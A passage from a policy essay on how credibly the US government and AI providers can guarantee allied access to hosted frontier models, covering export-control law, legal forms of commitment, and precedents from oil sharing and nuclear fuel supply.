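The promise also has to be kept for as long as the buyer uses the model. A fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it. But Washington and the provider can keep changing what a hosted model does, who may use it and whether it works at all, as Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out. The buyer depends on their goodwill that whole time.

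A promise of access depends on both the company that signs the contract and the government, which can overrule it. Concern for its reputation would ordinarily push a company to keep its word, but customers have little reason to punish it for obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski add that these companies answer to shareholders and creditors, and that their borrowing leaves them exposed if investors lose confidence. A company could fail before its guarantee expires.

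Governments change faster than most infrastructure, as the eighteen allies in the favoured tier of January 2025 learned that May. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the type-shift problem. An outsider may judge a government's intentions correctly and still be wrong a year later, because the officials have changed or the same officials now want something else. Elections also make patient officials act impatiently. An official who gives next year a weight of 0.95, but has a one-in-four chance of leaving office each year and cares only about losses that arrive before then, behaves as if d were about 0.71, which is close to the value for the impatient government in the table.

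Outsiders also struggle to tell a security reason from a pretext. Kydland and Prescott's remedy, a rule fixed in advance, can allow for changing circumstances, but only those that people can observe. A promise not to cut allies off unless the model is dangerous fails that test if the government keeps the evidence of danger to itself, as Anthropic complained in June. If allies excuse such a cut-off, they invite false claims of danger. If they retaliate against every cut-off, they also punish those made in good faith, and a government that expects retaliation may leave a dangerous model running for too long. *Chicago Policy Review* suggests that allies with higher-tier access should accept common cyber-security standards, incident reporting and limits on passing the technology on. An ally that can show it meets these conditions leaves the government fewer genuine reasons to cut it off, which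 makes a pretext easier to spot.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The classic answer to a commitment problem is to give up the freedom to break the promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller can see that this is more than the house is worth to the buyer. Schelling saw defence treaties between strong and weak states similarly, as a way for the strong state to surrender "an embarrassing freedom of choice".

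He also saw that the seller can undo the commitment by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A forfeit binds only if whoever holds it is hard to reach or has its own reasons to refuse. An ally that holds a forfeit against the country that defends it may be especially easy to persuade.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later distinguished two ways leaders make their intentions believable. They tie their hands when they arrange to be punished, typically by voters, if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they spend resources up front whatever happens later, as when they mobilise troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that this distinction resolved a long-standing confusion between making a commitment, which changes what one will want to do, and sending a signal, which shows others what one already wants.

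Fearon modelled leaders trying to prove that they would fight. Patell and Guest adapt his model to ask how the United States could prove that it would hold back. They are concerned about a future in which American AI is so powerful that rivals fear for their survival and consider attacking first. In the model, the United States is privately either restrained or aggressive, and a rival watches what it does before deciding whether to strike. Tying hands reassures the rival if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain. Sunk costs never reassure the rival, because an aggressive state has the most to gain from lulling it and so pays them as readily as a restrained one. Costs that the state must pay later however it behaves, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason.

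An ally worried about access should therefore give less weight to many friendly gestures. If Washington pays for joint research or trains foreign cyber teams, the spending shows interest in the alliance today, but it doesn't change G or L on the day of the crisis.

A data centre on the ally's soil is harder to classify. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that one act can both cost money whatever happens and change what a state will want to do later. Mobilising troops is expensive, but it also makes fighting more attractive by improving the odds in a war. A foreign data centre likewise costs money up front and might make serving the host country cheaper. But its operator can use the machines to serve users anywhere, so the building alone does not commit the operator to serving the host. In Slantchev's model, bluffing is possible when an act has both effects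 but not when it has only one. An ally that takes an American data centre as proof of future supply may be reading too much into it.

### When the producer state uses access as pressure

A promise can fail because the producer state interrupts an ally's AI supply to gain something, such as a tariff concession. The government knows what the ally will suffer and is counting on it. Penalties should work best in this case, because the government is weighing what it would gain against what it would lose.

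The easiest penalty to set up for breaking a promise is embarrassment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, though they cite a survey experiment in which domestic audiences did make assurances more credible. Voters presumably sympathize more with allies than with adversaries, and American companies that lost allied customers would complain. But Schelling pointed out that pledging a reputation works only if both the promise and the breach are visible. Voters may not notice a breach made through a quiet request to a provider, like the one OpenAI received in June.

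A statute would bind more tightly. In Schelling's account, an American negotiator who acts under a law that Congress will not reconvene to change has a firm position, and foreign governments can see that it is firm. A law requiring Congress's consent before anyone suspends an ally's access would make a promise to allies firm in the same way. American experience with war powers suggests that such a law would need careful drafting. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Patell and Guest recount how the executive branch argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and that its strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Schelling called this kind of reinterpretation casuistry, which leaves nobody able to say whether a commitment has been kept. An access law would be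 safer if it applied whenever a measurable event occurred, such as a service being unavailable to listed users for more than a set number of hours, whatever the government called its action.

Schelling's remarks on trade talks suggest another protection. If two countries are negotiating over cheese and cars, one can threaten a punitive tariff on something else, unless the other's negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. Allies could ask for a standing rule keeping AI access out of trade negotiations. A determined government could still break the rule, but the breach would be obvious and therefore easier to publicize.

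Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising than any of these, because it does not depend on anyone's outrage. The United States would place something valuable with a third party and would lose it by breaking its promise. They suggest that the United States keep a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke the agreement. In the table, a deposit worth 7 is enough to make a patient government keep its promise in a crisis.

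Patell and Guest worry that no politically feasible deposit could outweigh the gains from dominating the world. A cut-off meant to win a trade dispute would gain far less, so a much smaller deposit might deter it. It would be harder to find a host willing to seize American property during a dispute, since an ally under American military protection may not dare to. Patell and Guest consider such schemes far outside what Washington would accept today, and think it far from obvious that Washington should accept them.

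Automatic penalties take effect without anyone having to find the courage to impose them. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within a set period to keep them lifted. But this penalty applied only to Iran. The United States did not face it when it left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, many of them on foreign firms with no presence in America, over the protests of European governments. An automatic penalty is useful to allies only if it applies to the party whose promise they doubt.

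### When a domestic decision hits allies by accident

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that Washington acted for domestic cyber-security reasons in June 2026, not to extract anything from Europe. By his account, it chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

If he is right, penalties are the wrong remedy, because a larger L deters only people who take L into account. Proof of goodwill would not help either, since a government can wish its allies well and still forget to consider them. Leicht goes further and says that no economic incentive truly binds this administration, which is why he takes seriously the idea that middle powers should build their own frontier models. The controls lasted only 18 days, which is some evidence against his claim about incentives. Something changed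 officials' minds quickly, though Anthropic's concessions and complaints from American customers probably influenced them more than the allies did. Leicht still prefers access deals and mutual dependence if they can work.

A procedure that requires officials to consider allies would make an accident less likely. Patell and Guest suggest similar measures for reassuring rivals, including written rules for how the government uses its AI systems, more oversight by Congress, and a seat for the Pentagon's policy chief in the diplomacy about secret weapons programmes. For allies, a named official could be responsible for estimating how an order would affect their critical users before it takes effect. The government could also keep a current list of those users, so that even a hurried order exempts them by default. In June, the Commerce Department took only two weeks to write such a list for American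 organisations.

A promise to give notice has to be specific to be worth much. American law requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it and before it begins. The same law lets him postpone the report in some cases, provided he informs them "in a timely fashion", and Patell and Guest note that Congress and the White House have long disagreed about what that means. A promise to consult allies "promptly" would lead to the same kind of disagreement.

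Such a procedure need not weaken the power to withdraw a dangerous model. An official can estimate the harm to allied hospitals in an hour, and the order can still go ahead if the danger is grave. Making the estimate gives the official a chance to notice that a narrower order would be enough.

### When the provider keeps scarce capacity for itself

A provider short of chips may break its promise even if no government intervenes, by serving its own research or its best-paying customers first. Contracts deal with this by setting damages, but damages set in quiet times are usually too small in a crisis. Suppose a provider has sold a unit of capacity to a foreign hospital for 100 and another customer now offers 300. If it refunds the hospital and resells the unit, it is 200 better off, or 150 after a fixed penalty of 50. If the contract instead requires it to hand over the resale proceeds on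 top of the refund, it ends with nothing, whereas serving the hospital would have earned it 100.

The hospital would rather have the model than the money, so the clause is worth having only if it deters the provider from withholding access. The problem with Schelling's third party also arises here, because a provider can offer the hospital a settlement, and a hospital with a tight budget may take it. If the hospital's own government must also agree to release the provider from the clause, the provider has to settle with both.

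A stronger option is to make the diversion impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They discuss mechanisms built into chips that would limit what the chips can do, though the hardware may need several more years of development. Similar locks might one day reserve a block of machines for listed users. Patell and Guest observe that narrow limits are easier to verify than broad ones. For example, a missile that must check its location before it arms is easier to trust than one that must determine who started the war. Likewise, an inspector can check whether a set of machines is serving the listed hospitals far more easily than whether a provider's shortage was genuine.

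Where a reserve is too expensive, the wording of the promise matters more. Schelling noticed that people hold firm on principles and round numbers better than on odd figures. A union, for example, can defend "profit sharing" more convincingly than a demand for $2.07½ an hour. A provider that promises allied users 3.4% of its capacity will find reasons in a crisis why 2.9% is fair. It would have more trouble justifying a breach of a promise to cut allied hospitals' access no more deeply than American hospitals'. An auditor could easily check compliance from the provider's service records, if the provider agreed in advance to include those for the American hospitals.

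## Which legal forms can a promise take, and how firmly does each bind?

A promise to treat allied hospitals like American ones could be made in a company's blog post, a supply contract, a federal regulation or a treaty. Each protects users only to the extent that it can withstand an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, so we first need to establish how far the power behind that order reaches.

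### The power to override

The Commerce Department exercises the power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government does not publish the letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with its letter, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

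Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The government can impose interim controls under it, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. But the section applies to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment, and a challenger could ask whether hosted AI models have been through that process.

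The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The published text lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries in BIS's most restricted groups, but Denmark is not among them. The government could reply that Chinese intelligence might use a Danish account, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack software gives the fear of diversion a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

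### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's dangerous answers, and any use of the model. Weights fit the law best, but controlling the weights of a hosted model would affect only the provider's foreign staff. Dangerous answers might count as "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. That could justify blocking working attack code. To block every foreign user, the government would also have to show that the provider's filters could not stop such answers.

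The June letter treated any remote use by a foreigner as an export. But BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that using software over the cloud is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that the letter never identifies the controlled items the models are supposedly necessary for.

Members of Congress had also assumed that the law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for it. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). On 25 June, with Anthropic's models still switched off, the lobbying group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill, saying that BIS could not require a licence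 for remote use of controlled chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the same general account of the law in late July. The bill was then waiting for a Senate vote, and it had apparently not advanced by late November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three export-control measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the annual defence bill by early December, and this one is not among them.

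Allies have mixed interests in the bill. While it is pending, it is evidence that the June order went beyond the law, but enacting it would weaken that argument. The text covers any "foreign person" whenever the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk, although one cosponsor told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but it would not need their approval or have to consult allies. The Senate's version may be narrower. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. If the final definition covers rented chips but not finished models, the legal doubt about hosted AI will remain.

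No court has resolved that doubt. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion LegalTech, the American company that sued in June, asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to stop enforcement in the meantime. Legion argued in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and that Legion then dropped the case. Another customer would have to file a new suit, which could also end without a ruling.

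That customer would also have few legal options. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff must show that the department acted outside its powers or broke the Constitution. Judges differ on how far to trust a claim of national security. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a California judge found that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security grounds in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, the Act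 has no expiry date, so Commerce's power under it will not lapse.

### What a company can promise

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to European fears of being cut off. He publicly promised that Microsoft would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and would write that duty into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Microsoft would also keep copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to continue the service if it lost in court.

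If a provider pledges only in a blog post to fight an order to cut off access, it can later withdraw the pledge, and the customer can do little except complain. If the pledge is in a contract, the customer can sue a provider that fails to fight the order. But that contract doesn't require the provider to keep supplying the customer. The provider has to obey the order unless a judge suspends it, since a wilful breach of export law can mean up to 20 years in prison for the people responsible.

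HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. But that advice is for the company, whose interests can differ from those of its foreign customers. Anthropic's talks restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. A Danish customer with a contractual right to have the order contested would at least have had someone obliged to argue its case.

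Most commercial contracts contain no such duty, and they usually include a clause that excuses the provider when it stops service to comply with the law. Removing the clause achieves little, because American contract law generally excuses a party when a government order makes its performance impracticable, unless the contract assigns that risk to that party. A hospital would need wording that makes the provider pay even when a US government order stops the service. The provider would in effect be insuring the hospital against the actions of the provider's own government, and would charge accordingly. At best, the payment would cover a switch to another supplier.

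A provider can also change its terms in ways that make a cut-off easier. After the June order, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. With that information, it could apply another such order only to foreign nationals.

### What governments have declared

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is the only multilateral text in which the American government has promised access. It founded the supply-chain partnership that the EU joined in June. Its signatories say that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy, which elsewhere in the declaration includes frontier models. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Six months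 later, the American government barred people from the other six countries from using Anthropic's new models. It did not have to withdraw from the declaration to do so, because a government that has promised only to "endeavor" can say that it tried and failed.

The EU tried to get something firmer before it signed. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, made access to American chips and models his first request but went home without even an informal guarantee, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). France obtained an informal assurance that membership would not oblige the EU to copy American export controls on chips, and then dropped its objection to joining. So Washington was willing to give some assurances but chose not to give this one. Reiners thinks European fears of deliberate coercion are overblown, since Washington can press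 its allies in ways that do less damage to its own companies. He takes that as a reason for the United States to guarantee access.

The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026, is further from a promise than the previous text. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in its preamble, where the signatories recognise its importance. The main provisions define the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories should protect from hostile actors. The partners also proposed five working groups, including one on "safe harbors" and one on security and resilience. An ally could raise emergency access in either, but the declaration sets no timetable and creates no duty to keep a service running. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands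 and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards.

A user in a country that has signed Pax Silica has no legal remedy if its access stops, though its government can protest at the next meeting. Canada's government cannot do even that, because Pax Silica excludes Canada (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

### A published exemption

A licence exception lets companies export a controlled item without applying for permission, provided they meet its conditions. It is far more useful to a hospital than a declaration, because a provider's lawyers can read the conditions in advance and the provider can keep serving the hospital without asking anyone.

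The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers, came closest to such an exemption for AI. It extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies based in top-tier countries could receive advanced chips and controlled weights largely without individual licences. Each middle-tier country faced a national cap on chips, equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, though approved companies could get more. The rule did not cover hosted access, since the government did not then regard it as an export.

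In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. The exempt allies lost little at first, because the announcement also dropped the restrictions they were exempt from. The loss mattered a year later, when Commerce hurriedly restricted models and had no list of exempt allies ready.

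Allies could have done little to save the exemption, because BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and the limits on suing Commerce apply here too. An exception therefore protects users from a hasty order that leaves it in place, but not from an official who decides to remove it.

### Agreements between governments

A president can sign an executive agreement with an ally without asking the Senate. The agreement can set a notice period and commit the president to instruct Commerce accordingly, so it gives an ally more than a regulation does. But the next president can also leave it without asking the Senate. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, with each reversal following a change of party in the White House. An agreement made by the president alone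 also cannot override an Act of Congress. If Congress ordered a restriction, the ally could turn only to diplomacy, or to arbitration if the agreement provided for it.

A trade agreement offers more ways to enforce a promise. Geist (2026), in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, wants Canada to use the coming talks on the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which Washington declined in July to renew. His first demand is that American authorities hold Canadian firms to the same security requirements as American ones and never exclude them because of nationality. If Canada cannot get that, he wants it placed ahead of other allies in the queue. The first demand is better suited to an emergency guarantee because it leaves the United States free to withdraw a dangerous model from everyone, and an outsider can check compliance without seeing secret evidence. The text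 of the June order, which barred people by nationality, would itself have broken such a rule, and so would the later list of exempt organisations, which were all American.

A Canadian hospital could not enforce the rule on its own. The American law implementing the current agreement bars private parties from suing under it, so the hospital would have to persuade the Canadian government to request a panel of trade experts. Any of the three countries can leave on six months' notice, and the agreement expires in 2036 unless it is renewed.

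### Statutes and treaties

A ratified treaty is a less firm promise than it sounds. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate again. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way and Donald Trump the Open Skies Treaty, each on six months' notice. The Supreme Court also held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the United States internationally and still be unenforceable in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement it.

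A statute is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it, and it can give users a right to sue. For example, since 1988 the law that gives presidents emergency powers over foreign commerce has excluded the exchange of "informational materials". When the Commerce Department moved to ban the video app TikTok in 2020, three people who made their living from its videos sued, without needing TikTok or a foreign government to act for them. A federal judge in Pennsylvania relied on that exclusion to block the ban before its main provisions took effect. The protection lasted until Congress passed its own law against TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld.

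An equivalent for AI would bar Commerce from restricting listed allied users except on stated grounds, and would restore the right to sue that the Export Control Reform Act removes. Congress has shown no sign of wanting this. The export measures it advanced in 2026 mainly target China and would expand Commerce's powers or tighten its controls.

Congress can combine the two forms. The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave on one year's notice, but in December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an Act of Congress. That is probably the strongest protection an American promise can have, and Congress added it only after the military alliance had existed for more than seventy years.

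The table puts the forms in order, from the easiest for an American administration to undo or override to the hardest.

| Form | Who can undo it | Notice | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company; a government order overrides it | None | Complain publicly |
| Commercial contract | Either party, on its terms; a government order overrides it | As written, but none for an order | Sue for money, unless the contract or the law excuses the provider |
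| Political declaration | Any signatory | None | Ask its own government to protest |
| Licence exception | BIS | None | Very little, unless BIS exceeded its powers |
| Executive agreement | The president | As written, often months | Ask its own government to protest, or to arbitrate if the text allows |
| Trade-agreement chapter | In practice the president, though lawyers dispute it | Six months in the North American agreement | Ask its own government to request a panel |
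| Ratified treaty | In practice the president, unless Congress forbids it | Often six months to a year | Sue only if the treaty has force in domestic law |
| Statute | Congress | The time it takes to pass another Act | Sue, if the statute allows it |

### Why the security exception survives

Choosing a firmer legal form from the table does not remove the government's power to act on security grounds. Since 1947, the main world trade agreement has let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. The North American agreement contains a similar exception that does not list the circumstances in which it applies. Even if Canada won Geist's clause, Washington could still invoke the exception when Canada needed access.

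Governments would not sign without these exceptions, because they do not want foreign judges to weigh secret intelligence and cannot list every future danger in advance. The exceptions can be abused. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels found that a security exception did not justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. Still, a model that writes working attacks on software is a much better candidate for a security exception than imported steel. Without an exception, a government facing a dangerous model would have to leave it running or break the treaty, and breaking it once for a good reason would make later, unjustified breaches easier.

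A binding form still gives an ally things that a declaration cannot, including time to prepare for withdrawal. If a new administration wants to abandon the guarantee altogether, a year's notice lets a ministry move its systems elsewhere. Notice does not help a hospital whose service stops immediately under the exception.

A binding text can also require the government to publish its reasons. In June the administration disclosed neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security suggests that Commerce should have explained the threat, what would end it, and whether other companies' models were likely to face the same treatment. Commerce could do much of this without revealing secrets. Mayer Brown notes that BIS already has a public holding category for newly controlled items, where it could list the technical features of concern. An ally could then see whether a rival American model with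 the same features had stayed on sale.

Finally, a treaty can provide a body to hear complaints. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Russia argued that no panel could question its use of the security exception. The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had invoked the exception in good faith, then found in Russia's favour. The case took more than two years, so such a panel could not have restored access in June. But it could have ruled on whether nationality alone was a lawful reason to cut people off, and every ally could have cited that ruling when the next order came.

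## What did earlier guarantees of oil, nuclear fuel and satellite navigation achieve?

No legal commitment will stop a determined government from cutting off supplies, but states have relied for decades on foreign promises of oil, reactor fuel and satellite signals. For each promise, the record shows what would have triggered it, who would have decided, whether anyone ever used it, and whether those it covered acted as if they believed it.

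### The oil-sharing system of 1974

When Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, the industrial countries could respond together only by unanimous decision, so any one of them could have blocked a joint response. To fix this, sixteen governments signed a treaty in November 1974 that created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and settled most of the decisions in advance.

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as published on Likumi.lv, required every member to hold reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports. The members raised this to 90 days in November 1976, according to the IEA. If the group lost supplies equal to 7% of its normal consumption, each member had to cut its own by 7%, and a loss of 12% raised the cut to 10%. Members would then draw on their reserves and share the remaining oil by formula.

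Suppose the group normally uses 1,000 barrels a day and loses 100. The 7% cut brings its needs down to 930, but only 900 are arriving, so members must draw 30 from their reserves. A member that normally uses 100 barrels may now use 93. If it is responsible for a tenth of the group's required reserves, it supplies 3 itself and has a right to the other 90. If only 70 are reaching it, the other members owe it 20. The formula assumes that every member has the reserves and makes the cuts required of it, so a member that falls short of either must do without the difference.

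The IEA's founders had the agency's staff, the Secretariat, decide whether a loss of oil supply had reached the threshold for sharing. If it had, sharing would begin within 24 days unless the members voted to stop it. According to the IEA's official history, stopping it took about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60% of the votes, so the United States could not have done it alone.

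The members never activated the system in the twenty years that the history covers. They came closest during the Iranian revolution. In May 1979 Sweden asked for help under a rule for shortages affecting a single member, which bears the first 7% of its oil shortfall while the others make up the rest. Because the Secretariat had made no finding, Sweden needed a majority in its favour, and it found too little support. The Secretariat investigated and blamed the shortage on a severe winter, technical trouble with Soviet deliveries and price controls. Several oil companies offered to consider helping, and the shortage eased. A British minister told Parliament that two members had got through shortfalls above 7% in those years without the scheme (Hansard, 1982).

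The group as a whole never came near a 7% loss of oil supply, but the price of oil doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel at the end of 1980. The members had chosen a trigger they could measure, but it didn't account for the harm from higher prices. In June 1980 the agency's director narrowed the trigger further by ruling out strikes, ordinary operating difficulties and shortages likely to end soon.

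Outsiders doubted that members would share. In 1981 the GAO, the American government's auditor, listed data errors, misleading figures for emergency stocks and the lack of a proper way to settle price disputes. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked. Members kept buying oil to store, and seem to have trusted their own stocks more than other members' obligations to them. Their combined stocks rose from 113 days of net imports in 1979 to 168 in 1994, far above the requirement, although falling imports account for some of the rise.

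Releasing stocks together became the normal response. The war that began on 28 February 2026 cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the sixth such action since 1974 and the largest, according to the IEA (2026). Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that they had released about 330 million by mid-October and expected to exceed the original total. The release required a new political decision, which the treaty's founders had tried to make unnecessary, but the members agreed within two weeks because each could draw on oil it already controlled.

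The reserves did not replace all the lost oil. IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) puts the cumulative loss above 1.3 billion barrels, more than three times the March pledge. It credits new routes, other suppliers and flexible refiners, as well as stocks, with helping to fill the gap. Vaitheeswaran (2026), in *Crude Calculations*, argues that lower demand was the main cushion.

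### America's promise of oil to Israel

In September 1975 Israel agreed to return the Sinai oil fields to Egypt, and the United States alone promised to supply oil if Israel could not buy enough. The U.S. Department of State's *Memoranda of Agreement* left Israel to make its own arrangements in normal times. If Israel ran short while the United States could buy freely, Washington would meet all of Israel's normal needs. If an embargo hit the United States too, Israel would get a share set by the IEA formula, although Israel was not an IEA member. Israel would pay roughly the world price. Alongside the 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, Israel and the United States extended the arrangement to a total of fifteen years.

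The early text was vague about when the promise took effect. Some Israelis wondered whether its original five years had started at signature. Officials told them that the five years would start only when Israel invoked the promise, according to JTA's *Israelis Assured That Country's Oil Supply Is Not in Danger*, and the energy minister called the American commitment "very clear". In October 1980 the governments wrote detailed conditions, which Sharp (2014), in *1979 Memorandum of Agreement between the United States and Israel on Oil*, reprints:

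- Israel would notify the State Department, and the two sides would meet within two weeks to confirm the shortage. The United States would try to deliver within 60 days.
- Israel could also invoke the promise over price alone, if for 90 days it had paid more on average than the cost of the dearest fifth of American crude imports and had bought at least 60% of its oil through short-term, indirect deals.
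- If Israel lost one of its two main suppliers and could not replace it, it could claim 120 days' worth of that supplier's oil immediately.

The price condition covered the kind of harm that the IEA's trigger had just missed. A 1995 amendment simplified the price test and required the United States to act without delay when Israel lost a main supplier.

Washington also removed a legal obstacle in advance. American law banned exports of Alaskan oil, but Congress exempted countries that had signed a supply agreement before 25 June 1979. Israel had signed on 22 June and was the only country to qualify. The promise also covered little oil, because Israel used about 160,000 barrels a day, less than 1% of American consumption, according to JTA's *Israel, U.S. Sign Oil Agreement*.

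Israel never invoked its emergency oil supply agreement with the United States. The two governments renewed it in 1994 and 2004, then let it lapse in November 2014. They had still not renewed it when a group of senators asked the secretary of state to act, according to Globes' *US fails to renew emergency oil supply pact with Israel*. Israeli sources told Globes that the pact mattered because it existed. Ed Chow, an energy expert interviewed in Coffey's *Expert*, thought the lapse would do little harm, since Israel could buy oil far more easily than in the 1970s.

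The best evidence that Israel believed the promise is that it gave up oil fields after receiving it. But oil was only part of the bargain, since Israel was also getting a great deal else from Washington and Cairo. Israel also did not rely on the promise alone, as the 1980 terms allowed for Israeli reserves equal to six months of consumption.

### Nuclear fuel

Most nuclear reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. In the early 1970s the American government's plants did nearly all the enrichment for the non-communist world, under long contracts. In the summer of 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, decided that it had sold all their capacity. It stopped taking orders and left some foreign customers with only conditional contracts. The customers had done nothing to cause this shortage of capacity, and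 an AI provider could run short in the same way.

The United States changed its nuclear export terms in 1978 for political reasons. India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act made exports depend on the buyer opening all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. This condition also applied to existing customers after a grace period of about two years. The Act also required the president to renegotiate older agreements. Exports to the European Community stopped for some months in 1978 until it agreed to talks, then continued under waivers that presidents renewed every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

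India lost more. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the Tarapur power station with fuel for thirty years. India later refused the new inspections, and the American nuclear regulator declined to license further shipments. President Carter overruled the regulator in 1980, and the Senate let his decision stand by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel. India nearly lost a shipment despite its signed, fixed-term agreement because a later Congress had a serious reason to change the terms.

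Europe responded by enriching its own uranium, an effort that began before the Atomic Energy Commission's decision. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had signed the treaty behind their joint company, Urenco, in 1970, and France had organised a second group, Eurodif, in 1973. The decision gave both groups anxious customers, and the American near-monopoly was gone by the 1980s. After the last of the old American plants closed in 2013, the main commercial enrichment plant in the United States belonged to Urenco.

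A country that can make something itself also gets better treatment from others who make it. According to *AI has granted America vast new powers* in The Straits Times, the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear-weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology.

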